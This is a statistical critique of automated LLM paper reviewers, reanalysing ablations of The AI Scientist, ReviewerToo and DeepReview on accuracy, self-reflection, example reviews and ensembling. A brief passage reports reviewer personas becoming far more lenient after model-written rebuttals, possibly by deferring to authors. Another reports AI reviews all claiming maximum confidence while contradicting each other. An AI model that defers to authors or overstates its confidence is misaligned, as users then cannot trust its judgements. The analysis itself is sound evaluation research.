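The published error rates imply that, under GPT-4o's own verdicts, adding the example review corrected the decision on about 22 rejected papers and made it wrong on about 17 accepted ones. The rates are rounded, but a net gain of ten papers would still require at least about 40 changed decisions, 25 corrected and 15 made wrong. That split has a p-value of 0.15, and more changes with the same net gain would raise it.

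The base model is the exception. In the 2026 ablation, the error rates imply a balanced accuracy of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.70 for o4-mini. The p-value for this difference is between about 0.001 and 0.02, depending on how much the two models' errors overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. However, GPT-4o was so strict that a different decision threshold might have closed part of the gap.

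These tests treat each version's verdict on a paper as fixed, but a language model can reach a different verdict on a second run. Chandrahas points out that a model's scores can vary between runs by more than the reported gap between two models. Yamada and colleagues seem to have run the base version once, since they print the same scores for it in all three parts of their table. If that run happened to score low, every addition would look better than it is. Messing (2026) also found that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small, according to the summary in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

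### Balanced accuracy without the random draw

Yamada and colleagues added avoidable noise to their balanced accuracies by randomly discarding rejected papers to equalize the classes. With a sample of 34 acceptances and 66 rejections, this discards almost half of the rejected papers, and the score depends on which ones remain. If they did this once for each version, the random choice of papers alone would typically change balanced accuracy by about 3 points, which is as large as most of the reported gains.

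The draw is unnecessary because balanced accuracy can be calculated from the two published error rates, which use all the papers. The table below gives the results for the base version and its nine additions. The result for the one-example version uses a false negative rate of 0.09, which fits the rest of the published row. The printed rate of 0.15 would give 0.690.

| 2026 reviewer | Published balanced accuracy | Recomputed balanced accuracy | Published AUC |
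|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (base) | 0.72 | 0.700 | 0.70 |
| + accept when unsure | 0.56 | 0.560 | 0.56 |
| + reject when unsure | 0.73 | 0.705 | 0.70 |
| + vision model for figures | 0.69 | 0.710 | 0.71 |
| + 1 self-reflection round | 0.72 | 0.685 | 0.69 |
| + 2 self-reflection rounds | 0.70 | 0.715 | 0.72 |
| + 1 example review | 0.73 | 0.720 | 0.72 |
| + 2 example reviews | 0.68 | 0.675 | 0.68 |
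| + 3 reviews combined | 0.66 | 0.710 | 0.71 |
| + 5 reviews combined | 0.77 | 0.745 | 0.74 |

The largest correction is to the version with three reviews. Its published balanced accuracy is 0.66, compared with 0.72 for one review and 0.77 for five, a pattern that is hard to explain. The recomputed values for one, three and five reviews are 0.70, 0.71 and 0.745, so the dip was probably due to the random draw. These values are consistent with a gradual benefit from more reviews but, with so few papers, also with no benefit.

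The recomputed figures are also closer together, with every version between 0.675 and 0.745 except the one instructed to accept when unsure. The version with one example review, a component Yamada and colleagues left out of their final reviewer, is second at 0.720, only 2.5 points below the ensemble.

### Picking the best row

Yamada and colleagues chose the five-review version because it improved on all six measures. That test is weaker than it sounds, because the measures are not independent. On a given set of papers, the two error rates determine accuracy, F1 and balanced accuracy, and also AUC when it is calculated from verdicts. A version that lowers both error rates therefore improves the other measures too, unless differences in the random draw of papers offset the gain. If the two error rates varied independently, a component with no effect would lower both up to a quarter of the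 time. The ablation covers seven versions with an added technique, not counting the two prompt instructions, so one such success would be unsurprising even if none of the techniques had an effect.

The ensemble's lead is also about as large as chance would produce. If none of the seven techniques had any effect, and any two versions disagreed on 10 to 15% of the papers, then by a rough calculation the best of the seven would still score 3 to 4 points of balanced accuracy above their average, because one of them has to come first. The five-review version's recomputed score is 3.6 points above the average. Combining reviews may still help, but a real benefit of a few points would look much the same as luck in this ablation.

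Selection of this kind may help explain why the five-review ensemble's balanced accuracy fell from 0.77 in the ablation to 0.69 in the validation. Recomputing the ablation figure gives 0.745, which removes 2.5 points of that 8-point drop. The remaining 5.5 points could come from selection, sampling error or both, since a score of 0.745 on 100 papers has a margin of error of about ±0.08. Most of the change was in the false negative rate, which rose from 0.09 to 0.17. The ensemble therefore lost its advantage on this measure over the base version, which had a rate of 0.15 in the ablation.

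The validation result is the better estimate of how well the finished reviewer works. The 1,000 papers may include the ablation sample, but that sample would make up only a tenth of them and could not inflate the result much. The 2025 papers seem entirely separate. Testing a single o4-mini review on the same 1,000 papers could confirm or rule out a gain as large as the 4 points in the ablation. If its decisions differed from the finished reviewer's on 15% of the papers, a paired comparison would have a margin of about ±2.4 points on the difference in accuracy.

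### AUC and the decision threshold

A gain that is too large for chance may still come from a change in how readily the reviewer accepts papers. An AUC calculated from the reviewer's scores would show this. The 2026 supplement's description implies that the developers calculated AUC that way, but the published values seem to come from verdicts. In all 13 rows of the 2026 ablation, the reported AUC equals the recomputed balanced accuracy, allowing for rounding and using the corrected error rate for the one-example version.

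An AUC calculated from the overall scores of 1 to 10 would usually be higher than balanced accuracy at any one threshold, because it also counts correct rankings among the papers the reviewer accepts and among those it rejects. The published figures may therefore understate how well the reviewers rank papers, and they cannot show whether any component improves the ranking. Both versions of the reviewer give every paper an overall score, so the developers could calculate this AUC without generating new reviews.

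### Instructions that make the reviewer stricter

The two prompt instructions in the 2026 ablation show how much a change in strictness can affect accuracy. When told to reject if unsure, o4-mini accepted 32 of the 100 papers, down from 59. It wrongly accepted 18 fewer papers (12 instead of 30) but wrongly rejected 9 more (14 instead of 5), so it got nine more decisions right overall. This was the largest improvement in accuracy from any addition, more than double that of the five-review ensemble.

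That gain in plain accuracy depends on the test set having more rejected papers than accepted ones. The reviewer got 18 more of the 66 rejected papers right and 9 fewer of the 34 accepted ones. These changes almost cancel as shares of each group, so recomputed balanced accuracy rose only from 0.700 to 0.705. Plain accuracy would also have hardly changed on a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers. If Yamada and colleagues had judged components by plain accuracy, as Lu and colleagues did in 2024, this sentence in the prompt would have ranked first in the ablation.

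In a paired test, the gain in accuracy is not significant even in the most favorable case, where 18 decisions become correct and 9 become incorrect (p = 0.12). The fall from 59 acceptances to 32 is significant at the 0.01 level however the two versions' decisions overlap. The instruction made o4-mini stricter, but there is no good evidence that it made the model more accurate.

The strict prompt also provides a baseline for judging other components. Using it on about one paper in nine, chosen at random, and the base prompt on the rest would lower the false positive rate from 0.45 to 0.42 and raise the false negative rate from 0.15 to about 0.18. A component has to do better than this mixture to count as more than a change of strictness. The five-review ensemble does, with a false negative rate of 0.09 at the same false positive rate. If this gain is not due to chance, a change of strictness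 cannot explain it, but the difference between 0.18 and 0.09 is only three accepted papers.

Even an improvement in both error rates might not reflect better judgement of the research. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that their rejected papers were original submissions, while their accepted papers were camera-ready copies, which authors have often revised in response to reviews. A component that made the reviewer more sensitive to polish would therefore raise the reviewer's agreement with the human decisions, even though the people who made those decisions saw the unrevised papers.

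### Score thresholds in the 2024 tests

The 2024 score thresholds changed how strictly papers were judged after the model had written its reviews. For GPT-4o with one example review, a threshold of 6 raised balanced accuracy by 5 points, while adding the example review never raised it by more than 2. The larger gain therefore came from changing how the same reviews were turned into decisions.

The threshold also lowered plain accuracy from 0.70 to 0.66. Lu and colleagues cite the 0.70 when they discuss accuracy, but use results from the version with the threshold to claim superhuman F1 and human-level AUC. No single version of the reviewer has both an accuracy of 0.70 and an F1 of 0.57.

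GPT-4o's balanced accuracy rose 5 points because the threshold made its verdicts less strict, not because its judgement improved. A very strict or very lenient reviewer has a balanced accuracy close to 0.50, however well its scores rank the papers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 7 points when a threshold of 8 corrected its leniency. Both models could therefore distinguish between papers better than their own verdicts showed. A comparison of verdicts, such as the one between base models in 2026, can penalize a model for a poor default threshold.

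Choosing a threshold by looking at results on the test papers can also make a reviewer look better than it is. Lu and colleagues do not mention using a separate set of papers to choose theirs. The NeurIPS scale gives an independent reason for the threshold of 6, but there is no such reason for the threshold of 8 used for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They write that they had to use 8 to get calibrated results, which suggests that they chose it after seeing the model's scores, quite possibly on the same 500 papers.

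The resulting bias is probably no more than a percentage point or two of balanced accuracy, because only a few whole-number thresholds are plausible and 500 papers is a fairly large sample. The bias matters more when comparing components, because the gains there are about the same size. An experimenter could avoid it by choosing each version's threshold on half of the papers and comparing the versions on the other half.

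## Do self-reflection and example reviews help?

The published tests do not show that self-reflection or example reviews improve an automated reviewer's judgement. Self-reflection lets the model reconsider the paper but adds no new information, and two rounds of it mainly made o4-mini a little stricter. A single example review looks more promising, but its gains could be due to chance, and they disappeared with a second example. The gains may also depend on which review the developers chose as the example.

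### What a second look can correct

In their 2024 self-reflection prompt, Lu and colleagues ask the model to check its review for accuracy, add any other factors that matter, and make sure the form is in the correct format. Formatting errors are the easiest to fix this way. If software cannot read the form, the review gives no verdict, and a second attempt could make it usable. This helps only a model that has trouble with the template, as Llama 3.1 405B did. On a second pass, the model can also find a passage it overlooked, such as an experiment that addresses one of the weaknesses it listed.

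Rereading cannot give the model knowledge it lacks, because the text still has no figures and the reviewer does not search the literature. If the model does not know that someone published the same method two years earlier, it will probably still call the method new after five rounds of reflection. The instruction to keep to the spirit of the original review also discourages it from reversing its verdict.

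Lu and colleagues' final reviewer allowed five self-reflection rounds, but its printed review of the denoising paper still contains errors. The review includes a complaint that the paper does not clearly explain "the autoencoder aggregator" and a question about how different types of aggregators affect performance. The paper's method splits a denoising network into two branches and combines their outputs with learned weights. One could loosely call that combination an aggregator, but neither the idea nor the code that Lu and colleagues print includes an autoencoder.

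The review also doesn't mention a mistake that can be caught from the paper's text alone. The paper claims a 3.3% improvement on one dataset, although the error measure rose from 0.090 to 0.093. Lu and colleagues noticed this themselves. One review is not enough to establish how often self-reflection misses such errors.

The 2024 gain of 2 points from self-reflection probably came from comparing the plain reviewer with one that added only self-reflection. The project files copied by pradachan list such a run, which used GPT-4o and five rounds of self-reflection. Its review file is 851 kB and the plain reviewer's is 805 kB, so if both cover the same papers, self-reflection added only about 6% to the text. The model may have mostly repeated itself, or it may have rewritten its reviews without lengthening them. Neither AI Scientist paper reports how often a round changed a verdict or how often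 the model stopped early.

### The original method used outside feedback

The name Reflexion comes from a 2023 method by Noah Shinn and colleagues. In their version, a language model attempts a task, receives feedback on the attempt, writes a note on what went wrong and tries again with the note in its prompt. On programming tasks, part of that feedback came from running the code against tests. The model wrote the tests but could not know in advance whether the code would pass them.

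Other parts of The AI Scientist use loops with outside feedback. When an experiment crashes, the coding assistant receives the error message and can try up to four times to fix the code. The 2026 version also revises its papers using reports from software that checks the formatting and comments from a model that can see the figures. The reviewer's self-reflection loop gives the model no feedback on whether its verdict was right or which of its criticisms were mistaken.

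Research suggests that self-correction works better when a model has outside information about whether its answer is right. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Jie Huang and colleagues asked models to check and correct their answers to reasoning problems without telling them whether the answers were right. Accuracy generally fell, because the models changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Accuracy rose when the researchers used the known answers to decide when the model should stop revising. Reviewing a paper is less clearly defined than solving a math problem, so the result may not fully apply. But a model that reconsiders its decision to accept or reject a paper can also change a correct answer to a wrong one.

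*ReviewerToo* (2025) tests additions that do bring in outside information. Its ablations vary whether the system's several reviewer personas receive the conference's instructions, the authors' rebuttals and access to related literature. The paper concludes that all three are essential to closing the gap with human reviewers. A rebuttal is especially close to the feedback that self-reflection lacks, because authors can use it to point out what a reviewer got wrong.

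A persona called the "empiricist", given the conference instructions and access to the literature, reached an Elo rating of 1558, a chess-style score based on head-to-head comparisons. Versions without the literature scored 1332 or lower. Under the standard Elo formula, the full version would win about 79% of comparisons with the best of these. This is a large difference, but Elo does not measure agreement with accept-or-reject decisions, so the ratings can't be compared directly with the AI Scientist results.

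### Did two rounds improve o4-mini's judgement or make it stricter?

Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyze yes-or-no judgements, separates these two effects. It assumes that the reviewer places each paper on an internal scale of quality and accepts those above a cutoff. It also assumes that the accepted and rejected papers each form a bell curve on this scale, with the same width. The distance between the centers of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"):

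d′ = z(1 − false negative rate) − z(false positive rate)

Here z converts a share into the matching point on a standard bell curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, and moving the cutoff does not change d′. For o4-mini without additions, the calculation is z(0.853) − z(0.455) = 1.05 + 0.11 = 1.16.

The table shows the results of this formula for both sets of AI Scientist tests. The o4-mini rows use the counts inferred earlier, 34 accepted and 66 rejected papers, and the GPT-4o rows use the published error rates.

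| Reviewer | Share of papers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, base | 59% | 1.16 |
| + reject when unsure | 32% | 1.13 |
| + 1 self-reflection round | 60% | 1.13 |
| + 2 self-reflection rounds | 54% | 1.20 |
| + 1 example review | 62% | 1.43 |
| + 2 example reviews | 56% | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o verdict, no example | 19% | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o verdict, 1 example | 11% | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o score of 6, no example | 48% | 0.66 |
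| GPT-4o score of 6, 1 example | 42% | 0.78 |

The instruction to reject when unsure nearly halved the number of papers that o4-mini accepted but barely changed d′. A change in strictness should have this effect, so the result is a useful check on the method.

Two rounds of self-reflection had a similar but smaller effect. They raised d′ by only 0.04, while the cutoff moved towards rejection by about 0.14 in the same units. The reviewer accepted five fewer papers out of 100, four of which the conference had rejected. This is weak evidence of better judgement, because the conference had rejected 30 of the 59 papers that the base version accepted. Turning five of those 59 acceptances into rejections at random would do at least this well 19% of the time.

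The reviewer was about as lenient after the first round as before it, and the whole shift in leniency came with the second, so the two rounds do not form a trend either. The margin of error on each o4-mini d′ is at least ±0.6, so the results are compatible with a moderate benefit, no effect or some harm.

Self-reflection also requires extra model calls. With two rounds, one review takes three calls, which could instead produce three separate reviews.

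### Do reasoning models make self-reflection redundant?

A reasoning model can reconsider its first assessment and reread passages before it fills in the review form, so a separate self-reflection round might repeat that work. This would explain why self-reflection seemed to help GPT-4o in 2024 but did little for o4-mini, and why Yamada and colleagues could leave it out.

This is only a hypothesis. GPT-4o's gain of 2 points may have been luck, in which case there is no difference between the models to explain. The two teams also used different numbers of rounds. And the 2024 prompt told GPT-4o to reject a paper when unsure, so a self-reflection round that found new weaknesses could have made it less sure and led it to reject more papers. That can raise plain accuracy without improving judgement.

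An experimenter could test whether reasoning makes self-reflection redundant by running a reasoning model and an ordinary one on the same papers, each with zero, two and five rounds of self-reflection. If it does, d′ should rise with more rounds for the ordinary model and stay flat for the reasoning model. If d′ stays flat for both, the more likely explanation is that rereading without feedback does not help. The AI Scientist's code makes this experiment easy to set up because the numbers of rounds, examples and reviews are separate settings. One user's script on Hugging Face sets them to five rounds, one example and one review.

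### What an example review can teach

An example review can show a model things that are hard to put into instructions, such as how long a review should be, how specific its criticisms should be, and how human reviewers weigh a paper's flaws against its merits. A real review that lists four weaknesses and still gives a 6 shows that a publishable paper can have several flaws, which could help a model that treats every flaw as a reason to reject.

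A single example review may also pull the model towards that review's overall score and verdict, whatever paper the model is reading. Tony Zhao and colleagues found a bias of this kind when they tested GPT-3 on classification tasks in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021). GPT-3 favored answers that were common among the examples in its prompt, and when it had only one example, it often repeated that example's answer. The much newer models used as reviewers may be less prone to this, but the AI Scientist tests don't rule it out.

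The content of an example review can also leak into the new review. This might explain the phrase "autoencoder aggregator" in the review of the denoising paper, since the prompt contained a human review of some other paper. Searching the human review for "aggregator" would be a quick test. Lu and colleagues describe the concerns in the denoising review as valid and do not comment on the phrase.

Examples also make the prompt longer. One example that includes the full text of the paper it reviews roughly doubles the input, and two roughly triple it. The model then has to keep the paper under review separate from the example papers.

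### One example compared with two

A single example raised d′ in all three comparisons in the table. For GPT-4o's own verdicts, d′ rose from 0.79 to 1.04, but balanced accuracy fell by a point because the example made an already strict reviewer stricter, which lowers balanced accuracy but not d′. Each GPT-4o figure has a margin of error of roughly ±0.3, and two of the three comparisons use the same GPT-4o reviews, so the three gains are weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

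With o4-mini, adding one example review corrected the verdict on a net two accepted papers and made it wrong on one rejected paper. The version with two examples wrongly rejected seven accepted papers and wrongly accepted 29 rejected ones, compared with three and 31 for the version with one. The two-example version's d′ of 0.97 is the lowest of the o4-mini versions in the table. If examples mainly taught the model how to use the scale, a second one should have helped, or at least done no harm. The longer prompt might have distracted the model, or the second review might have been a poor example. But the two versions differ in accuracy by only two papers, which may be due to chance.

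The effect on strictness was also inconsistent. Adding one example review made GPT-4o accept fewer papers under both decision rules but made o4-mini accept slightly more. The two teams may have used different examples. If they used the same one, a simple pull towards its verdict would not explain the difference, because it would have moved both models in the same direction.

### The choice of example

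Neither team reports testing different reviews as the example. Yamada and colleagues changed the number of examples but not which reviews they used, and pradachan's copy of the 2024 files lists no run with more than one example. The published gains were therefore measured with particular example reviews, and another review might have given a different result.

Adding more test papers would not solve this problem. Suppose that some example reviews raise accuracy by 4 points and others lower it by 2. Testing one of them on 10,000 papers would measure that example's effect precisely but would not show what a typical example does. A better experiment would draw perhaps 20 past reviews at random, including both acceptances and rejections, and run the same papers with each. This would show whether examples that give high scores make the model more lenient, and whether any benefit remains after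 averaging over the examples.

Another option is to turn the habits of human reviewers into general guidelines, so that the model does not see any individual paper's score. *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review* (2026) includes such a guideline, called "reviewer-imitating". One of its questions is whether the paper has an ablation study that justifies each component, with a note that reviewers of good papers often praise such studies. According to another note, reviewers who intend to accept a paper tend to phrase its weaknesses as constructive questions.

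Guidelines written this way can list signs of a favorable review as if they were signs of a good paper. For example, the same guideline includes a question about whether the reviewer's summary accurately captures the paper's core contributions. The answer may help someone predict a decision from a human review, but an automated reviewer writes the summary itself, so the answer would reflect how well the model had read the paper rather than whether the paper deserved acceptance.

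## How many reviews should be combined, and how?

Combining several reviews of a paper helps only to the extent that the reviews make different mistakes. Reviews that one model writes from the same prompt share many mistakes, so the benefit is usually small, and most of it comes from the first few reviews. In the system with the largest published gain, a meta-reviewer combined reviews written from different points of view. The meta-reviewer also read a rebuttal and checked the reviewers' claims against the paper, so the gain did not come from combining reviews alone.

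### The arithmetic of averaging

Suppose a reviewer writes k reviews of every paper, each review's overall score has the same variance across papers, and any two reviews' scores correlate at r. The variance of the average score is then this fraction of a single review's variance:

r + (1 − r)/k

The formula comes from adding k variances of 1 and k(k − 1) covariances of r, then dividing by k². Averaging shrinks the part of the score that varies between reviews, 1 − r, and leaves the shared part, r, unchanged.

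If a single review's score correlates with the human score at c, and any two reviews' scores correlate with each other at r, the average of k reviews correlates with the human score at c / √(r + (1 − r)/k). For five reviews with c = 0.30 and r = 0.8, averaging reduces the variance to 0.8 + 0.2/5 = 0.84 of a single review's and raises the correlation with the human score to 0.30/√0.84 = 0.33. If r is 0.5, the variance falls to 0.60 and the correlation rises to 0.39.

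| Reviews averaged | r = 0.8 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| No limit | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.67 |

If r is 0.8, combining an unlimited number of reviews would raise the correlation only to 0.34, and combining five would provide about three-quarters of that gain.

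A high r limits how much another review can add, though it is not necessarily a fault, since two excellent reviewers would agree by both being right. Developers can estimate r without any human data by running the reviewer twice on the same papers. They can then use r and c to predict how well any number of combined reviews would agree with human decisions, and could check that prediction with a single test.

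Averaging helps human reviews more than automated ones because human reviewers agree less with each other. Lu and colleagues put the correlation between two human reviewers of the same ICLR paper at 0.14. At that level, averaging four reviews multiplies their correlation with an outside measure by 1.68, compared with 1.08 for four automated reviews that correlate with each other at 0.8.

Averaging also changes how strict a fixed decision threshold is. If single scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, about 16% of papers reach a threshold of 6. The average of five reviews with r at 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.77, so only about 10% of papers reach 6, even though the expected score for each paper is unchanged. An experimenter who compares one review with five should therefore choose a separate threshold for each.

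The same correlation affects error bars when researchers use an automated reviewer to compare other systems. Yamada and colleagues did this to test whether the AI Scientist writes better papers when it runs more experiments. At each setting they generated six papers, ran the reviewer five times on each, and calculated a standard error from the 30 results. If the five reviews of each paper correlate at 0.8, the true standard error is about twice what 30 independent results would give.

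### Mistakes that repeated reviews share

Averaging the AI Scientist's five reviews reduces random variation, but it cannot correct a mistake that the model makes every time, such as scoring papers a point too high.

Voting has the same limit. If a model would accept a paper 60% of the time, a majority of five independent samples would accept it 68% of the time. If the model would accept it 90% of the time, the majority would accept it 99% of the time. Voting makes the verdict on each paper more predictable, whether or not that verdict is right. Accuracy rises only if the model's more frequent verdict is the right one for most of the papers on which its verdict varies between samples.

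This may be why the AI Scientist's final reviewer remained so lenient. Even with five reviews, it accepted 52% of the rejected papers from 2025. If o4-mini usually accepts a weak paper, asking it four more times will seldom change the outcome.

### Giving the reviewers different roles

Giving the same model several roles is one way to make its reviews differ. In *ReviewerToo*, Gaurav Sahu and colleagues ran OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b with personas such as a "theorist", who emphasizes formal rigor, and an "empiricist", who emphasizes experiments. A "critical" persona leans towards rejection and a "permissive" one towards acceptance. Each persona recommends one of five outcomes, from oral presentation to desk rejection (rejection without review), and the team also scored the recommendations as accept-or-reject decisions.

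The table shows results on 1,963 ICLR 2025 submissions. The balanced accuracies are the figures the paper reports as recall, because balanced accuracy is recall averaged over the two classes.

| Reviewer or combination | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Theorist | 0.719 | 0.721 |
| Default, no special role | 0.706 | 0.715 |
| Pedagogical | 0.703 | 0.689 |
| Empiricist | 0.676 | 0.661 |
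| Critical | 0.536 | 0.501 |
| Permissive | 0.468 | 0.503 |
| Majority vote, top three | 0.712 | 0.700 |
| Majority vote, all | 0.751 | 0.752 |
| Average, all | 0.648 | 0.650 |
| Meta-review, top three | 0.748 | 0.763 |
| Meta-review, top three plus "base" | 0.612 | 0.636 |
| Meta-review, all | 0.818 | 0.801 |
| Average human reviewer | 0.839 | 0.841 |

The top three are the theorist, pedagogical and empiricist personas. With 1,963 papers, each accuracy has a margin of error of about ±2 points, so this test can detect much smaller differences than the AI Scientist ablations could.

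These accuracies are not comparable with the AI Scientist's, because the papers in this test set are easier to tell apart. Sahu and colleagues included every oral and spotlight paper, the conference's two highest tiers, but only 300 of the 3,115 accepted posters. Top-tier papers therefore make up 66% of the acceptances in the test set, compared with 16% at the conference. The rejections include 500 withdrawn papers and 70 desk rejections. The human baseline is also inflated, because the human reviews helped determine the decisions they are scored against.

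The majority vote of all the personas was 3.2 percentage points more accurate than the theorist, the best single persona. That is a difference of about 63 papers, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The vote of the top three personas was no more accurate than the theorist alone.

That weak result indicates that the underlying model gets many of the same papers wrong whichever persona it is given, even though the reviews differ. The three personas have an average accuracy of 70%, so a majority vote would be right about 78% of the time if their errors were independent. It was right only 71% of the time. In a simple model where every pair of personas has the same error correlation, that correlation would have to be about 0.5 to produce this result, though anything from 0.4 to 0.8 would fit within the margin of error.

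Extreme personas contribute little to a vote. The critical persona rejects almost every paper and the permissive one accepts almost every paper, as their balanced accuracies of 0.50 indicate. Their votes usually cancel out, so the gain from using all the personas probably came from the other personas.

### Using different models

Reviewers that run on different base models are more likely to make different mistakes, because developers train the models differently. But adding a less accurate model can make the combination worse. Suppose one reviewer's scores correlate with the human scores at 0.30 and another's at 0.20. If the two reviewers correlate with each other at 0.8, their average correlates with the human scores at 0.26, less than the better reviewer alone. If they correlate at 0.2, the average reaches 0.32. In this example, an equal-weight average improves on the better reviewer alone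 only if the correlation between the two is below about 0.39.

Different systems can disagree about the same paper. *Research Analysis*, an informal web page, compares three AI reviewers that scored the same papers for Agents4Science, a conference for research by AI systems. Their scores differed by an average of 2.4 points on a six-point scale, and by at least 3 points for 49% of the papers. In one case, one reviewer called a paper fundamentally flawed and another called it outstanding.

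Much of this disagreement comes from some reviewers scoring more generously than others. Their average scores were 2.3, 3.0 and 4.2, a gap of 1.9 points between the strictest and the most lenient. Subtracting each reviewer's average from its scores would remove that difference. The remaining disagreement could be useful independent judgement, but it could also be noise. Reviewers that score at random also disagree a great deal, and combining their scores doesn't help.

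Different systems can also share a bias. *Can AI replace human paper reviewers*, a blog post about the same data, reports that on papers with both kinds of review, AI scores averaged about one point higher than human scores. If all three systems score too high, averaging them would not remove that bias.

### Means, votes and weights

A mean score keeps more information than a vote. At a threshold of 6, scores of 6, 6 and 2 count as two votes to accept, and so do scores of 9, 9 and 5, although the means are 4.7 and 7.7. But with a mean, a single extreme score can decide the outcome.

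This drawback may explain why averaging did so badly with the *ReviewerToo* personas, where its accuracy was 0.648, compared with 0.751 for a majority vote. The personas recommend categories, which must be turned into numbers before they can be averaged. If desk rejection is 1, rejection 2, poster 3, spotlight 4 and oral 5, then one recommendation of an oral and four of rejection average 2.6, which rounds to a poster, so the paper would be accepted even though four of the five personas recommended rejection. If Sahu and colleagues used a scale of this kind, their result is evidence against the scale, but only weak evidence about averaging ordinary review scores.

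When the three Agents4Science reviewers' scores are averaged, a reviewer that is equally generous to every paper pushes more papers over a fixed threshold but doesn't change their ranking. For example, adding two points to all of one reviewer's scores raises every paper's average by the same 0.67. The blog post's author is therefore only partly right that averaging lets the most generous reviewer outweigh the others. A reviewer has more influence on the ranking when its scores are more spread out, and dividing each reviewer's scores by their standard deviation corrects for this.

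A developer can give better reviewers more weight. The best weights depend on each reviewer's accuracy and on how much its errors overlap with the others', so the developer needs papers with known decisions to estimate them. Equal weights are best for five samples from one prompt, because no sample is expected to be more accurate than another.

Two ways of weighting reviews don't require human decisions, but both have problems. The first weights reviews by the confidence that the model reports. This would have made no difference at Agents4Science, where all 751 AI reviews gave the maximum confidence of 5, including reviews that reached opposite conclusions about the same paper. The second gives more weight to reviewers that agree with the rest. This can identify an unreliable reviewer, but it also gives more weight to reviewers that share the majority's mistakes and less to one that notices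 a flaw the others missed.

### What an area chair adds

In the AI Scientist, using an ensemble adds both more reviews and the area-chair step. The reported 4-point gain in accuracy could come from either change, or from chance.

By the inferred counts, the five-review ensemble accepted 59 of the 100 papers, the same number as the single review, even though its area chair is instructed to be cautious and find consensus.

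The area chair sees the reviews and the NeurIPS guidelines but not the paper, so it can notice that one reviewer raised a serious objection that the other four did not, but it cannot check whether the objection is correct. Its main advantage over a vote is that it can consider the reviewers' reasons. If four reviewers praise the experiments and one points out that the authors tuned their method on the test data, a good area chair should side with the one, but the instruction to find consensus discourages this.

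Developers could separate the effects of the two changes with little computation. They could calculate a majority vote and a mean score from the verdicts and scores in the five existing reviews, without running the model again. Giving the area chair just one review would show the effect of the area chair step alone. Anyone who applies a threshold to the final score also needs to know whether it is the area chair's own score or an average of the five reviews' scores, since the two can differ and an average can contradict the area chair's verdict.

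*ReviewerToo* (Sahu and colleagues) allows a partial comparison of voting and meta-reviewing because it reports both for the same groups of personas. The meta-review was 3.6 points more accurate than the vote for the top three personas and 6.7 points more accurate for all personas. These results are the best published signs that a meta-review can do more than count opinions.

But their meta-reviewer receives much more information than the AI Scientist's area chair. It reads the reviews, a rebuttal that another model writes on the authors' behalf, and sometimes the reviewers' replies. It then checks the reviewers' claims against the paper and a summary of related literature, discards unsupported claims and weighs the rest by importance. Some of its advantage could come from this checking, which might also improve a single review.

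More reviews did not always help the meta-reviewer either. Adding the reviews that the results table calls "base" to the top three lowered its accuracy from 0.748 to 0.612. The published figures suggest that it had become very lenient, accepting at least 90% of the papers that humans had accepted and around two-thirds of those they had rejected. An added review can do less harm in a vote, where it counts only once, than with a meta-reviewer, whose whole decision can change because of one persuasive review.

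### Letting reviewers respond

Human reviewers usually see the authors' reply and one another's reviews before the decision, and a developer can have automated reviewers do the same. Sahu and colleagues tested a short version of this, in which the automated reviewer read a model-written rebuttal, responded once and gave a new recommendation.

Rebuttals made the individual personas' decisions worse in the paper's ablation, although the paper lists them among the steps essential to closing the gap with human reviewers. For personas with the conference guidelines and access to literature, F1 fell from 0.719 to 0.636 for the theorist, from 0.682 to 0.630 for the pedagogical persona and from 0.707 to 0.604 for the empiricist.

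The personas accepted far more papers after reading the rebuttals. The ablation table labels two columns as false positive and false negative rates, but the numbers match the main results only if they are the shares of accepted and rejected papers that the persona classified correctly. If so, the empiricist accepted 13% of the rejected papers before the rebuttal and about 52% afterwards. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the model may be deferring to authors it assumes are human.

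The simulated rebuttals made the personas less able to tell accepted papers from rejected ones, so a change in leniency does not explain the whole decline. The measure d′, which should stay the same if only leniency changes, fell from 1.19 to 1.04 for the theorist, from 1.18 to 0.71 for the pedagogical persona and from 1.02 to 0.59 for the empiricist. This may be because the model can write a persuasive defence of almost any paper and can promise new experiments or code that no one has produced. Rebuttals from real authors might contain more useful information, so this result applies only to simulated ones.

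Discussion also reduces the benefit of averaging, because reviewers who have read the same rebuttal or one another's reviews make more similar errors. Collecting separate verdicts before any discussion preserves whatever independence the reviewers had and lets a developer check whether the discussion improved on a simple vote.

### Several reviewers in one output

A model can also simulate a panel of reviewers in a single output. In *DeepReview*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepReviewer, a 14-billion-parameter model, on data derived from ICLR reviews. It writes the opinions of several simulated reviewers and then a combined assessment. The user can choose how many reviewers to include, and the team tested every number from one to six.

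Zhu and colleagues found that adding reviewers consistently improved results on what they call scoring tasks, which include the accept-or-reject decision and the errors in the overall rating and soundness score. Results on other tasks were irregular but still trended upwards, with larger gains for ranking papers than for picking the better of two. The irregularity was most noticeable when the number of reviewers was not four, and they suggest it arose because their training data centred on papers with about four reviewers.

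That explanation is plausible, since a model that has mostly learned to write four opinions may handle one or six less well. Sampling error could also contribute. The test seems to have used 652 papers from ICLR 2024, and a Spearman correlation on that many papers has a margin of error of about ±0.07. Adding reviewers also makes the output longer, so the model may benefit from writing more about the paper, regardless of which reviewer each passage is attributed to.

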